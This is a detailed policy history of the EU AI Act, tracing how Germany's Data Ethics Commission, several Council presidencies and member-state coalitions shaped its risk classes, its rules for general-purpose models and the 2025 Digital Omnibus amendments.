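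| Level 3, regular or significant potential: as level 2, plus possible approval by an authority before use | High risk: rules on data, documentation and human oversight, and a check before sale, often by the provider itself |
| Level 2, some potential: labelling, a published risk assessment and later checks | Limited risk: duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake, for example |
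| Level 1, zero or negligible potential: no special rules | Minimal risk: voluntary codes of conduct |

The two schemes look less alike when applied to particular systems. Hansen gives the panel's examples for spam filters, pricing and weapons. The German level shown below for credit scoring is inferred from the panel's criteria.

| System | German level | Class in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
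| Spam filter | 1 | Minimal risk |
| Software that sets prices in a shop | 2 to 4, higher if it personalises prices or the shop has market power | Minimal risk |
| Software that scores a person's creditworthiness | Probably 3, or 4 for a dominant credit agency | High risk |
| Autonomous weapons | 5 | Outside the law |

The panel wanted one general test that would assign a risk level to any system, including new uses. The European Commission's proposal instead listed high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Pricing was not on the list, so a shop that used AI to charge some customers more would have had no new duties. Both would have imposed strict rules on credit scoring, but the proposal let providers certify their own systems, whereas the panel wanted an authority to check them first. The proposal excluded military systems, so it did not cover autonomous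 weapons, which the panel had given as an example of something to ban.

German industry disliked the panel's broad scope. In *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the digital industry association Bitkom complained that the panel had found potential for harm even in a drinks machine's algorithm. This is a little unfair, since the panel put drinks machines at level 1, where no special rules apply. Bitkom worried more that general regulation on this basis would create bureaucracy and work against the government's plan to promote AI.

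Soon after the proposal came out, Wendehorst compared the two schemes in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. She found that the Commission had taken up many of the panel's points, including the risk-based approach, the broad definition of AI and the choice of existing authorities as supervisors. But she warned that the similar pyramid and colours should not distract from "very important differences". The proposal contained hardly any independent checks and gave individuals no rights of their own, not even to an explanation of a decision about them. Its ban on manipulation covered only physical or psychological harm, so it left out manipulation of what people buy or how they vote.

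The final Act of 2024 is closer to the panel's position on some of these points. It lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and it bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Parliament had pressed for both changes, so the German government deserves little credit for them.

The resemblance between the pyramids also depends on the Commission's picture of the Act being accurate. Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that it distorts the Act, which explicitly defines only the high-risk class. The Commission draws the transparency duties as a "limited-risk" layer, but they apply alongside the other rules, so a high-risk system that talks to people must meet both sets. Apart from the bans, the main dividing line is therefore between high-risk systems and all others. The panel had treated chatbots in much the same way, recommending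 a label wherever people might mistake a machine for a human, whatever the system's level.

### What Brussels did with the German report

On 19 February 2020, four months after the panel reported, the European Commission published a white paper on AI, a discussion document that often precedes a bill. It accurately described the German plan in one sentence, as a "five-level risk-based system of regulation" running from no rules to a complete ban. In the next two sentences, it described a prototype of a Danish "Data Ethics Seal" and a voluntary certification system for AI in Malta. The Commission then warned that, without an EU approach, there was "a real risk of fragmentation in the internal market".

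This passage shows that officials in Brussels knew the German report, which is more than the record shows for most national precedents. But they cited it as a reason for the EU to act, without endorsing its five levels. The passage was also weak evidence of fragmentation. The Danish and Maltese schemes were voluntary, and the German report was advice to a government. Because the panel had also asked for an EU law, its report did little to show that Germany was about to regulate alone. However, the European Commission added later in the white paper that several member states were exploring national legislation.

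The Commission's own plan was much simpler than the panel's. It had a single threshold, and only "high-risk" applications would face new obligations. An application would generally have to meet two conditions to count as high-risk:

- it belongs to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy;
- the particular use is itself likely to create significant risks.

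A hospital's appointment software would not count as high-risk because, although healthcare is a high-risk sector, scheduling appointments is not a high-risk use. The European Commission would always treat recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. Other applications would remain under existing law, with a voluntary label available to companies.

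By February 2020 the European Commission had read about the German report's five risk levels and chosen two. If the report influenced the AI Act's risk classes, it did so over the next 14 months, when the Commission moved from a single threshold to bans, high-risk rules and separate transparency duties.

### Germany asks for more levels

The German federal government had a chance to press for the panel's scheme when the Commission asked for comments on the white paper. In its reply, it asked the Commission and the member states to develop a classification scheme together, with more than two levels. It doubted that existing law was enough for systems just below the high-risk line. It wanted the scheme to reflect both the size and the probability of harm, and to leave harmless applications without any special control.

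All of this matches the panel's advice, and the reply uses the panel's term for potential for harm, *Schädigungspotenzial*. But the government's 28-page reply never mentions the panel, and it does not ask for five levels, advance approval by an authority or live supervision. It suggests only that the EU examine whether to ban certain applications. The consumer federation vzbv saw this as timid. Its *Evaluierung* (2021) concluded that both the European Commission and the German government were well behind the panel's recommendations and appeared to be under strong pressure from business. It urged Berlin to argue for the recommendations more firmly in the negotiations on the AI Act. The federation was not neutral, since it had helped to write the panel's report, but the German reply supports its criticism of Berlin.

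The government also criticised the two-part test for high risk because it would miss dangerous uses outside the listed sectors. It argued that the Commission should rethink the definition if it already needed exceptions for recruitment and biometric identification. The Commission dropped the test, and its April 2021 proposal listed particular uses instead.

Germany's reply also asked for a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents and incidents. The proposal included both, with a public register and a reporting duty limited to serious incidents. The Commission could have drawn both rules from EU law on medical devices, so they are weak evidence of German influence, despite how specific the requests were. The German government called its reporting scheme a "vigilance system", which is the established term in that law, and the EU had already decided to create a database of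 medical devices.

A more unusual request was for security agencies to register their AI systems with a separate central body. The final Act has something similar, a non-public section of the register for police, migration and border authorities. But interior ministries in other countries had the same interest, so this is also weak evidence of German influence.

Members of the panel could also reach the European Commission without going through the German government. Wendehorst commented on the white paper in *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*, written with Schneider, and Nemitz worked inside the Commission. The panel's ideas may therefore have reached Brussels more through its members than through the government. That would resemble data protection, where national regulators also spoke to the Commission for themselves.

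### Where else the risk classes could have come from

In June 2018, a month before Germany appointed its panel, the European Commission set up its own High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The guidelines, published in April 2019, contain seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. More than 350 organisations then tested a checklist based on them. The white paper's requirements for high-risk systems clearly build on this work.

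In its second report, in June 2019, the group recommended that regulators distinguish several classes of risk, respond more strongly as the likelihood or impact of harm rises, and take a precautionary approach to "unacceptable" risks. This was four months before the German panel reported, so Germany was not the first to propose the general principle. However, the group did not set out a complete scale of risk levels with measures for each, as the panel did.

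EU product safety law is a more likely source for how the AI Act works in practice. For decades the EU has required manufacturers of products such as machinery and toys to meet general safety requirements, document that they have done so and sometimes have an outside body check the product. The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk systems. Medical devices also have four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, with more outside checking in the higher ones. The product safety approach explains several of the differences that Wendehorst criticised. Under product safety law, manufacturers often certify their own products, and a person harmed by a product normally has no right to an explanation from the manufacturer.

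The GDPR also ties duties to risk, partly because governments asked for this in the Council in 2012. Before a company processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk, it must assess the effects on people. If it can't reduce the risk enough, it must consult the data protection authority. The GDPR may be a common source for both schemes, since Hansen says the panel used the GDPR's concepts. The panel thought that a future EU law on algorithms might need to be more flexible than data protection law, and wanted to replace the GDPR's general restriction on fully automated decisions with a graduated system.

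Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It applies only to federal government departments, which must answer a questionnaire before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The system's score on the questionnaire places it at one of four impact levels, which range from minor, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive has no level for banned systems. Like the German report, which came six months later, it gives weight to whether harm can be reversed, but it resembles the AI Act only in using graded levels.

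Sources other than Germany account for most of the AI Act's structure. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in July 2019, before the German panel reported, and the expert group had already recommended risk classes. By early 2021 digital rights groups and many members of the European Parliament were campaigning for bans on some uses of facial recognition. The European Commission would very probably have proposed a law with a high-risk class and a few bans whatever the panel had written.

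This leaves a narrower case for German influence. The Data Ethics Commission set out the whole range from no rules to a ban in a single pyramid, and the German government asked for more than two risk levels when the European Commission was planning two. The European Commission then moved in that direction. The German panel probably made this choice easier to explain and defend, and the pyramid may well be its most durable contribution. Its most distinctive measures, a test for every algorithm and live supervision of dangerous systems, were not adopted.

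### Fourteen governments ask for lighter rules

In October 2020, while the Commission was drafting the AI Act, Denmark led a group of 14 member states, including France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Sweden, that wanted less regulation. In a non-paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, their ministers accepted a risk-based law but asked the Commission to make high-risk AI "the exception rather than the rule". They preferred to start with existing law, then add voluntary labels, self-regulation and technical standards, with binding rules only for serious risks that existing law does not address. Their position was close to that of some companies, according to a summary of *Politico*'s report on the paper.

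Some of this was Denmark's own argument. In its reply to the white paper a few months earlier, the Danish Government had asked for a review of existing law so that new requirements would not overlap with old ones. The non-paper repeats the point about overlap.

Germany did not sign the paper. It held the Council presidency at the time and, as a chair that is supposed to be neutral, had reason not to sign such papers. But it also disagreed with the substance, because it doubted that existing law was enough for AI systems below the high-risk threshold.

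Germany and the fourteen governments nevertheless both opposed classifying AI systems as high-risk by sector and use alone, and both wanted the Commission to consider how likely and how severe the harm would be. Germany feared that the test would miss dangerous systems, while the fourteen feared that it would cover too many. More than half of the member states had therefore objected to the test before the Commission abandoned it in 2021, so Germany's reply alone cannot explain the change.

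There were also enough signatories to block a law, and they represented about half of the EU's population. They were not threatening to vote against a bill, and nothing bound them to vote together later. Still, to get the AI Act passed, the European Commission had to keep the high-risk class small enough for several of them to accept. It estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would fall into that class, which is consistent with the signatories' wish to make high-risk AI the exception.

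The Commission's proposal left out the voluntary label, Denmark's favourite instrument, and kept only voluntary codes of conduct for systems below the high-risk line. The fourteen governments were thus more successful at limiting the binding rules than at adding an idea of their own, as such coalitions usually are.

### Germany in the chair without a bill

Germany chaired the Council from 1 July to 31 December 2020. It had an expert report, a position on the white paper and control over the Council's timetable, but there was no AI bill to schedule or redraft. The Commission had planned to present its legislation in the last quarter of 2020, which would have left Germany only a few weeks to work on it. The bill came in April 2021, during Portugal's presidency, and Germany will not hold the presidency again until the 2030s.

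Germany could still put AI on the Council's agenda and try to get governments to agree on principles. It drafted conclusions on how the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to AI. Conclusions are non-binding political statements that all 27 governments normally adopt together. Poland objected to the phrase "gender equality", so on 21 October 2020 Germany issued the conclusions in the presidency's name, with the support of the other governments.

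The Commission cited the conclusions in the explanatory memorandum to its AI Act proposal, as a call to deal with the opacity, complexity, bias, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour of some AI systems. But four of those five features already appear together, in the same order, in the Commission's white paper, which discusses bias separately. Germany had largely repeated the Commission's own diagnosis, with the endorsement of 26 governments. This let the Commission show that governments wanted action on fundamental rights, but it did not change the Commission's view of the problem.

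In the same month, EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI. Germany did not chair their meetings, although Chancellor Merkel had as much say as any other leader.

The government was no more specific at home. In December, the last month of its presidency, the Bundesregierung (2020) published an update of its national AI strategy, and vzbv found the update's plans for a legal framework too vague. If Germany had wanted to promote the five levels, it could have circulated a non-paper with draft articles. It seems to have used its presidency to build agreement on rights in general and left the classification of systems to the European Commission.

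### Advice that left less trace

Denmark received expert advice on data ethics before Germany did. In November 2018 a Danish expert group recommended a data ethics council, a seal for responsible companies and a requirement that companies report on their data ethics policies. The government acted on all three. The reporting rule requires the country's largest companies to include information about their data ethics policies in their annual reports. The OECD's page *Denmark* describes it as presumably the first rule of its kind in the world.

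The Danish measures went further than anything Germany did with its panel's advice, but they have no clear counterpart in the AI Act. The Commission mentioned the Danish seal in its white paper and proposed a voluntary label, then dropped the idea. This is probably because the Danish advisers designed measures that one country could adopt alone and that were mostly voluntary for companies. The German panel had designed a law for the EU to pass, which was closer to what the Commission needed once its president had promised legislation.

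The German parliament also had an expert inquiry into AI, which published its final report at the end of October 2020. By then the consultation on the white paper had been over for four months and the Commission already had the panel's report. vzbv noted that many of the inquiry's recommendations for consumers, such as transparency and quality requirements, matched the panel's. Any officials who read the inquiry's recommendations would have found little new in them.

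The German Ethics Council, a permanent body that advises the government and parliament, published *Humans and Machines* (2023) on 20 March 2023. The Ethics Council examined AI in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and considered whether AI extends or reduces people's ability to act for themselves. It gave detailed advice on each field but no general scheme for sorting systems by risk. EU governments had already adopted their general approach on the AI Act in December 2022, so Germany could no longer easily bring new ideas into the Council of the EU's text. The European Parliament was still working on its position, but by that spring its negotiators were mainly arguing about the length of the high-risk list and about general-purpose models, which neither the Data Ethics Commission nor the 2021 proposal had treated as a separate class.

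## Council presidencies and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Its list of high-risk uses did not fit a model that can rank job applicants, write poems and fix computer code, because the developer has not chosen any one purpose for it. Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that few people outside the field had heard of general-purpose AI at the time.

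The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Slovenia, France, the Czech Republic, Spain and Belgium each handled the subject while chairing the Council, and readers can trace how the rules developed almost month by month through their drafts.

### Slovenia writes an exemption

Slovenia took over the Council presidency in July 2021 and went through the whole proposal with national officials in eight meetings. On 5 October it asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 governments replied, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021). Slovenia then redrafted Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes, and added a new Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems".

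The new article exempted general-purpose AI systems. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), by the digital policy think tank Open Future, reprints the recital explaining the exemption, under which selling or using such a system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Anyone who sold the system under their own name for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, became the "provider" and took on all the duties. A small recruitment firm that built on an American company's model would have had to answer for software it had not trained and could not inspect, while the American company would have had no obligations to it.

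Slovenia may not have come up with this idea itself. Its draft came after the 18 sets of comments, and several governments had said that the proposal divided responsibility badly between the companies that build a system and those that adapt it.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, called the Slovenian change "a double-edged sword". It weakened the Act, but it also created a place in the law where later drafters could add duties that applied only to general-purpose systems. France added such duties less than six months later.

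### France turns the exemption into duties

On 13 May 2022 the French presidency deleted Article 52a and put three new articles in its place, as the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) sets out. Under Article 4b, the developer of a general-purpose system that others might use for high-risk purposes had to meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems itself. These covered:

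- risk management (Article 9);
- the quality of training data (Article 10);
- technical documentation (Article 11);
- most of the information that users need (part of Article 13);
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

France left out the rules on logging and human oversight, presumably because they depend on how a customer uses the system. Developers would check their own compliance, keep their documents for ten years and give companies that built on their systems the information they needed.

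Article 4c exempted developers from these duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. Article 55a exempted micro, small and medium-sized companies altogether.

Governments discussed the French draft on 17 May but had not agreed on a common position when France's term ended in June. By then France had finished the first full redraft of the bill and reached deals on the two platform acts.

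Eighteen months later, France led the opposition to binding duties on model developers. One explanation is that a chair has to write what most governments can accept, so its draft doesn't reliably show what its own country wants. But French interests had also changed, because Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, had only existed since April 2023. Mistral would probably have been exempt under France's draft because it was a small company.

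### The Czech general approach and ChatGPT

The Czech presidency kept the French principle but removed most of its immediate effect. In its draft of 23 September 2022, the requirements no longer applied directly. Instead, after an impact assessment, the Commission would decide how to apply them through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it makes under the supervision of a committee of national officials (Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022)). All 27 governments accepted this as part of their general approach on 6 December 2022. The Commission would have to consider technical feasibility and market developments, among other things (Council of the EU's press release *Council of EU* (2022)).

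The governments had agreed that developers should have duties, but not what those duties should be. This made unanimity easier, and it left the Council with almost no position to defend once Parliament wrote detailed duties.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the vote and too late to affect the Czech wording, which was ten weeks old. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe how the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems then surprised EU legislators. Within months, general-purpose AI, which had occupied a few officials, was the most public part of the negotiations.

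Sweden chaired the Council in the first half of 2023 and mostly had to wait for Parliament, which adopted its position on 14 June. The Council's text covered systems that might be put to a high-risk use. Parliament's Article 28b placed duties on general-purpose models themselves, which it called "foundation models", before anyone had built them into a product. It set out those duties in the law instead of leaving them to the Commission. Developers would have to find and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and, for generative models, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

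### Spain negotiates without a mandate

In May 2023 Spain told other governments that AI would be the focus of its presidency from the first day, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. By 24 October the negotiators had held four trilogues and agreed on many of the easier articles. To reach a compromise on models, Spain proposed two tiers, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models than for the rest. On 7 November it added a plan for supervision, which Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises. Under this plan, the Commission alone would investigate developers and would have to subject high-impact models to adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

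France and Germany objected to the tiers (Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*). Spain could not ignore this, because the Council's general approach of December 2022 dealt with AI systems and gave Spain no agreed position on models. On 10 November 2023, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting together because Spain had no clear mandate (Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023)). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said a few days later that when he left the room he would have put the chance of passing the Act at "maybe 0% or 10%" (IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

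### The paper from Paris, Berlin and Rome

On Saturday 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a two-page non-paper, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Its central argument is that risk comes from how people apply AI and not from the technology. The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose systems, meaning finished products, but opposed what they called "un-tested norms" for the models underneath. In place of these they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would work like this:

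1. Each developer writes a model card, a short public document about its model. It might give the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training), the intended uses and limits, and the results of tests for bias and security.
2. An AI governance body helps to write guidelines and can check the cards.
3. Companies can report a developer that breaks the code, and the authority publishes suspected violations.
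4. Nobody faces a penalty at first. If developers repeatedly break the transparency rules and do not correct the problem, the EU could create penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.

In practice, the paper would have made only the model card mandatory, and developers' own "best practices" would largely have determined what went on it. The paper suggested that the codes could follow principles the G7 had just agreed. The three governments also rejected the two tiers, so the developer of the most capable model would have had the same duties as a start-up.

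Fortune (2023) attributed the paper to national industrial interests. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, a developer with funding from SAP and Bosch. In France, Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder, former digital minister and ally of President Macron, led the company's lobbying. The two governments were fairly open about these interests, arguing in the negotiations that companies such as Mistral would suffer under the rules. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that regulating applications rather than technology was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). The explanation fits Italy less well because it had no developer of similar standing.

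The tiers would not obviously have hurt either company. The upper tier was for the largest models, which in 2023 were almost all American. Zenner's *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* later listed eleven models that the EU would probably have put in that tier in 2023, and none came from an EU developer. The list includes some fairly small models, so it is broader than the final rules. A start-up could still worry that it would enter the upper tier just as it caught up with its rivals, and it would have had the lower tier's duties from the beginning.

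### Why three large countries were one short

Germany had about 19% of the EU's population, France about 15% and Italy about 13%. Their combined share of about 47% was well above the 35% needed to block a law, but blocking also requires four governments, so they were one short.

| Governments against | Governments in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 53% | Adopted, because only three oppose |
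| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 53% | Blocked |
| France, Italy, Austria | 24 | 70% | Adopted |

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to form a blocking minority, and Austria already had doubts about the bill, though mainly over data protection and biometric surveillance. Spain therefore had to treat the three as a possible blocking minority. They could also ask to postpone the decision, which threatened the bill because Parliament would stop work before the June 2024 elections. After their paper appeared, Table.Media reported that a qualified majority for statutory rules on models was no longer foreseeable.

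The three governments had much less power to get their own plan adopted. That would have taken a qualified majority in the Council and the agreement of Parliament, whose negotiators rejected the paper at once. All three also wanted the rest of the AI Act, so carrying out their threat would have harmed their own interests.

### Spain's answer and the Commission's draft

Spain responded briefly in public, saying that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement. The main reply came from the Commission, which circulated its own compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper (Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023)). The compromise kept the tiers, weakened the rules in other respects and became the basis for further talks, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Brussels Signal's *Spain working to rescue EU AI regulation amid French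 revolt* (2023) reported that Spain's next version drew on the Commission's and added suggestions from Parliament.

Spain put a draft to the 27 ambassadors on 28 November and asked whether their governments could accept it. The covering note, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), describes the draft as a merger of the Council's Article 4b and Parliament's Article 28b that also took account of the "most recent feedback from the delegations". Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the three large countries still did not support Spain's approach as ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December. Spain nevertheless had its revised mandate by the end of that day. Either no fourth government would join the three, or they had decided that the new draft conceded enough.

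The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose models during the first session, which lasted 22 hours, and reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight on Friday.

| Subject | France, Germany and Italy, 18 November | Spain's draft, 28 November | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Model card | Documentation, model evaluation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
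| Extra duties for the most capable models | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattacks | The same, plus model evaluation with adversarial testing |
| Who has the extra duties | Nobody | Two thresholds: 10^26 operations in training and 10,000 business users | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others |
| Codes | Replace binding duties | One way to prove compliance | One way to prove compliance |

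The threshold, which is based on the total number of calculations used to train a model, was the most important number in the negotiation. A computer performing 10^18 calculations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10^25 and more than three years to reach 10^26. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 calculations. The final threshold therefore covers GPT-4, which the Council's would have excluded. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) acknowledges that the agreed figure is below the Council's mandate, though above what Parliament first wanted.

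Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed on general-purpose models, while the Council got more of what it wanted on police use of AI, including exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. Spain may have given way on models, where member governments were divided, to hold firm on policing, which mattered a great deal to many interior ministries. No document shows that anyone agreed to this trade.

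### What the three governments got

The timing is weak evidence that the paper shaped the Act. The Commission's compromise came only one day after the paper, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to the text, although the Commission had known of the French and German objections for more than a week.

The drafts contain some traces of the paper. A footnote in Spain's text of 28 November proposes a recital on the use of model cards. The final rules also separate models from the systems built on them, as the three governments had suggested. Companies could not be fined in the first year, which resembles the governments' wish to start without penalties. The use of codes is weaker evidence of the paper's influence, because the GDPR and the Digital Services Act already used codes to help companies comply.

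The Act did not adopt the paper's distinctive proposals. The three governments wanted a single tier of rules, codes instead of legal duties, and no fixed penalties. The Act has two tiers, legal duties, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to sign a code must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

Without the paper, Parliament and Spain would probably have agreed on something close to Spain's plan of early November. The main difference from the final Act might have been in testing. Spain's plan required the Commission to run adversarial evaluations of high-impact models, whereas the Act requires developers to test their own models and only allows the Commission to test them. The three governments may have won that change and a few months' grace period on fines.

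### Belgium's vote

Belgium took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2024 and inherited a political deal that it could not easily change. Officials spent the month aligning the recitals with the articles, while France and Germany lobbied for looser rules on the most powerful models. On 26 January, Belgium sent ambassadors the complete text and asked them to endorse it as agreed with Parliament.

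With the elections a few months away, this was close to the take-it-or-leave-it offer in the setter model, and the alternative was no AI Act. A government that disliked the chapter on general-purpose models had to decide whether accepting the chapter was worse than losing the whole law.

Germany moved first, when Wissing said on 30 January that it would support the Act. His party, the Free Democrats, had opposed the deal inside the governing coalition. If the coalition had stayed divided, Germany would probably have abstained, which counts as a vote against. Without Germany, France, Italy and Austria would have needed another country with at least 5% of the EU's people, such as Poland or Spain, to block the Act (see the last row of the population table).

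France then changed its position too. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France had obtained regular updates of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital on copyright. The drafts partly support this. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a trilogue draft from a file dated 6 December, empowers the Commission to change the threshold, and its recital on training data does not mention trade secrets. Belgium's note of 26 January describes an obligation to adapt the threshold and a recital that protects trade secrets. The text therefore moved in France's direction in those weeks, although the notes do not identify who asked for the changes. A threshold that rises with the technology suits a developer trying to catch up, because it delays the developer's entry into the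 upper tier.

The ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February 2024. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), they also gave the Commission several follow-up tasks, at the request of Germany and France in particular. Alessio Butti, the Italian official in charge, praised his government's "decisive contribution" (Briganti, *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, 2024), but the drafts show no contribution from Italy alone.

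### The rules in force

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and ministers approved it in May. It took effect on 1 August. In the final numbering, Article 51 contains the 10^25 threshold, Article 53 sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and Article 56 covers the codes of practice. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

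The code of practice came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. It has one chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is only for developers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Companies commented alongside academics and campaign groups. In its note, Belgium had expected industry to write the code with governments taking part. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards.

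The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) followed eight days later. Under their rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so many developers have only the basic duties.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies whose interests had helped prompt the 2023 paper. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In July 2025, Mistral also joined Airbus, ASML and others in an open letter urging the Commission to pause parts of the Act (Jokic (2025), in *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

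The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, so it has had its full powers for only four months. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The 2026 revision of the Act clarified that the AI Office also supervises a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company made both (Council of the EU's *Timeline*).

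### What the chairs contributed

The Council's drafts came well before Parliament's. Slovenia's clause predated ChatGPT by a year and Parliament's vote by 18 months. The links between the Council drafts are also unusually well documented. France explained in its note that its articles replace Slovenia's, and Spain named the Czech Article 4b in its note as one of its two sources.

Very little of the early wording lasted. Slovenia's exemption disappeared within six months, France's list of high-risk requirements disappeared within another four, and the Czech plan for implementing acts was dropped in the trilogues. The clearest exception is the French draft's requirement that developers give companies building on their systems the information they need, without prejudice to trade secrets and intellectual property. Article 53 contains much the same duty, but this is only weak evidence of French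 influence, because the idea is fairly obvious and Parliament wanted something similar.

The threshold, the summary of training data and the duties aimed at the model itself came from the negotiations of 2023. Parliament had proposed the summary and the duties, and by late November the Commission was writing the text that everyone else amended. The 6 December draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2". Spain's strongest claim to having shaped the content is the two tiers, which it proposed in the autumn and kept in the text although three of the four largest governments opposed them. Verfassungsblog (2023) credits the tiered approach to Parliament as well as to Spain.

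After ChatGPT's release, Parliament would very probably have demanded rules for general-purpose models whatever the earlier presidencies had written. But the early drafts got governments used to the idea that developers should have duties, and all 27 had accepted it before the subject drew wide public attention. This probably made it harder for France, Germany and Italy to argue in 2023 for leaving these models out of the law.

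Spain's control of the timetable may have mattered more than any of the drafting. Spain held the last trilogue in the first week of December and kept negotiators there for more than 37 hours. If it had let the talks run into 2024, Belgium would have had about three months to find a deal before Parliament broke up for the elections. If Belgium had failed, the file would have passed to a new Parliament and Commission at a time when European leaders were more worried about competitiveness and companies such as Mistral had more influence. The rules for models would then probably have been weaker and might not have included a second tier.

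## Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland in the chair: rewriting digital rules in 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025, less than 16 months after the AI Act took effect, the European Commission proposed to amend it. The amendment was one of two bills in the Digital Omnibus. (An omnibus is a bill that changes several laws at once.) The other, the data bill, would change the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive (which governs cookies), the Data Act (which covers access to data from connected products) and the rules for reporting cyberattacks. EU leaders had called for action on competitiveness in October 2024, after reports on the EU's economy by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi.

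Denmark held the Council presidency until the end of 2025, Cyprus followed in January 2026 and Ireland took over in July. All three used the same working group, the Antici Group on Simplification. The Council has since released many of the group's papers, including governments' written comments. The papers often show what each government wanted, but seldom who thought of an idea first.

### Denmark's four questions

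The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in two stages. Systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, had to comply from 2 August 2026. AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, had another year. But the technical standards setting out how to comply were late.

The Commission wanted to link the start of the rules to its own judgement of when companies were ready:

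1. The Commission decides that enough support, such as standards and guidelines, is available.
2. The rules apply six months later to Annex III systems and 12 months later to Annex I systems.
3. If the Commission makes no such decision, the rules apply anyway from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I).

Denmark had about six weeks of its term left when the bill arrived. On 10 December it sent governments a discussion paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), for a meeting five days later. Denmark asked them whether the timetable needed extending, what should trigger the start, how long the delay should be and whether the two groups of systems should have different dates. On the trigger, governments could choose the Commission's mechanism, that mechanism with a stronger role for themselves, a timetable that did not depend on support measures, or another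 solution.

These questions separated the Commission's final dates from its power to bring them forward, so a government could accept the dates and reject the power, as the Council later did. Denmark also asked governments for their positions only on the timetable, although the bill also changed rules on staff training, sensitive data, registration and supervision. It explained that governments had to agree before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise start. The focus on timing also suited Denmark, which in 2020 had led the 14 governments asking for lighter AI rules.

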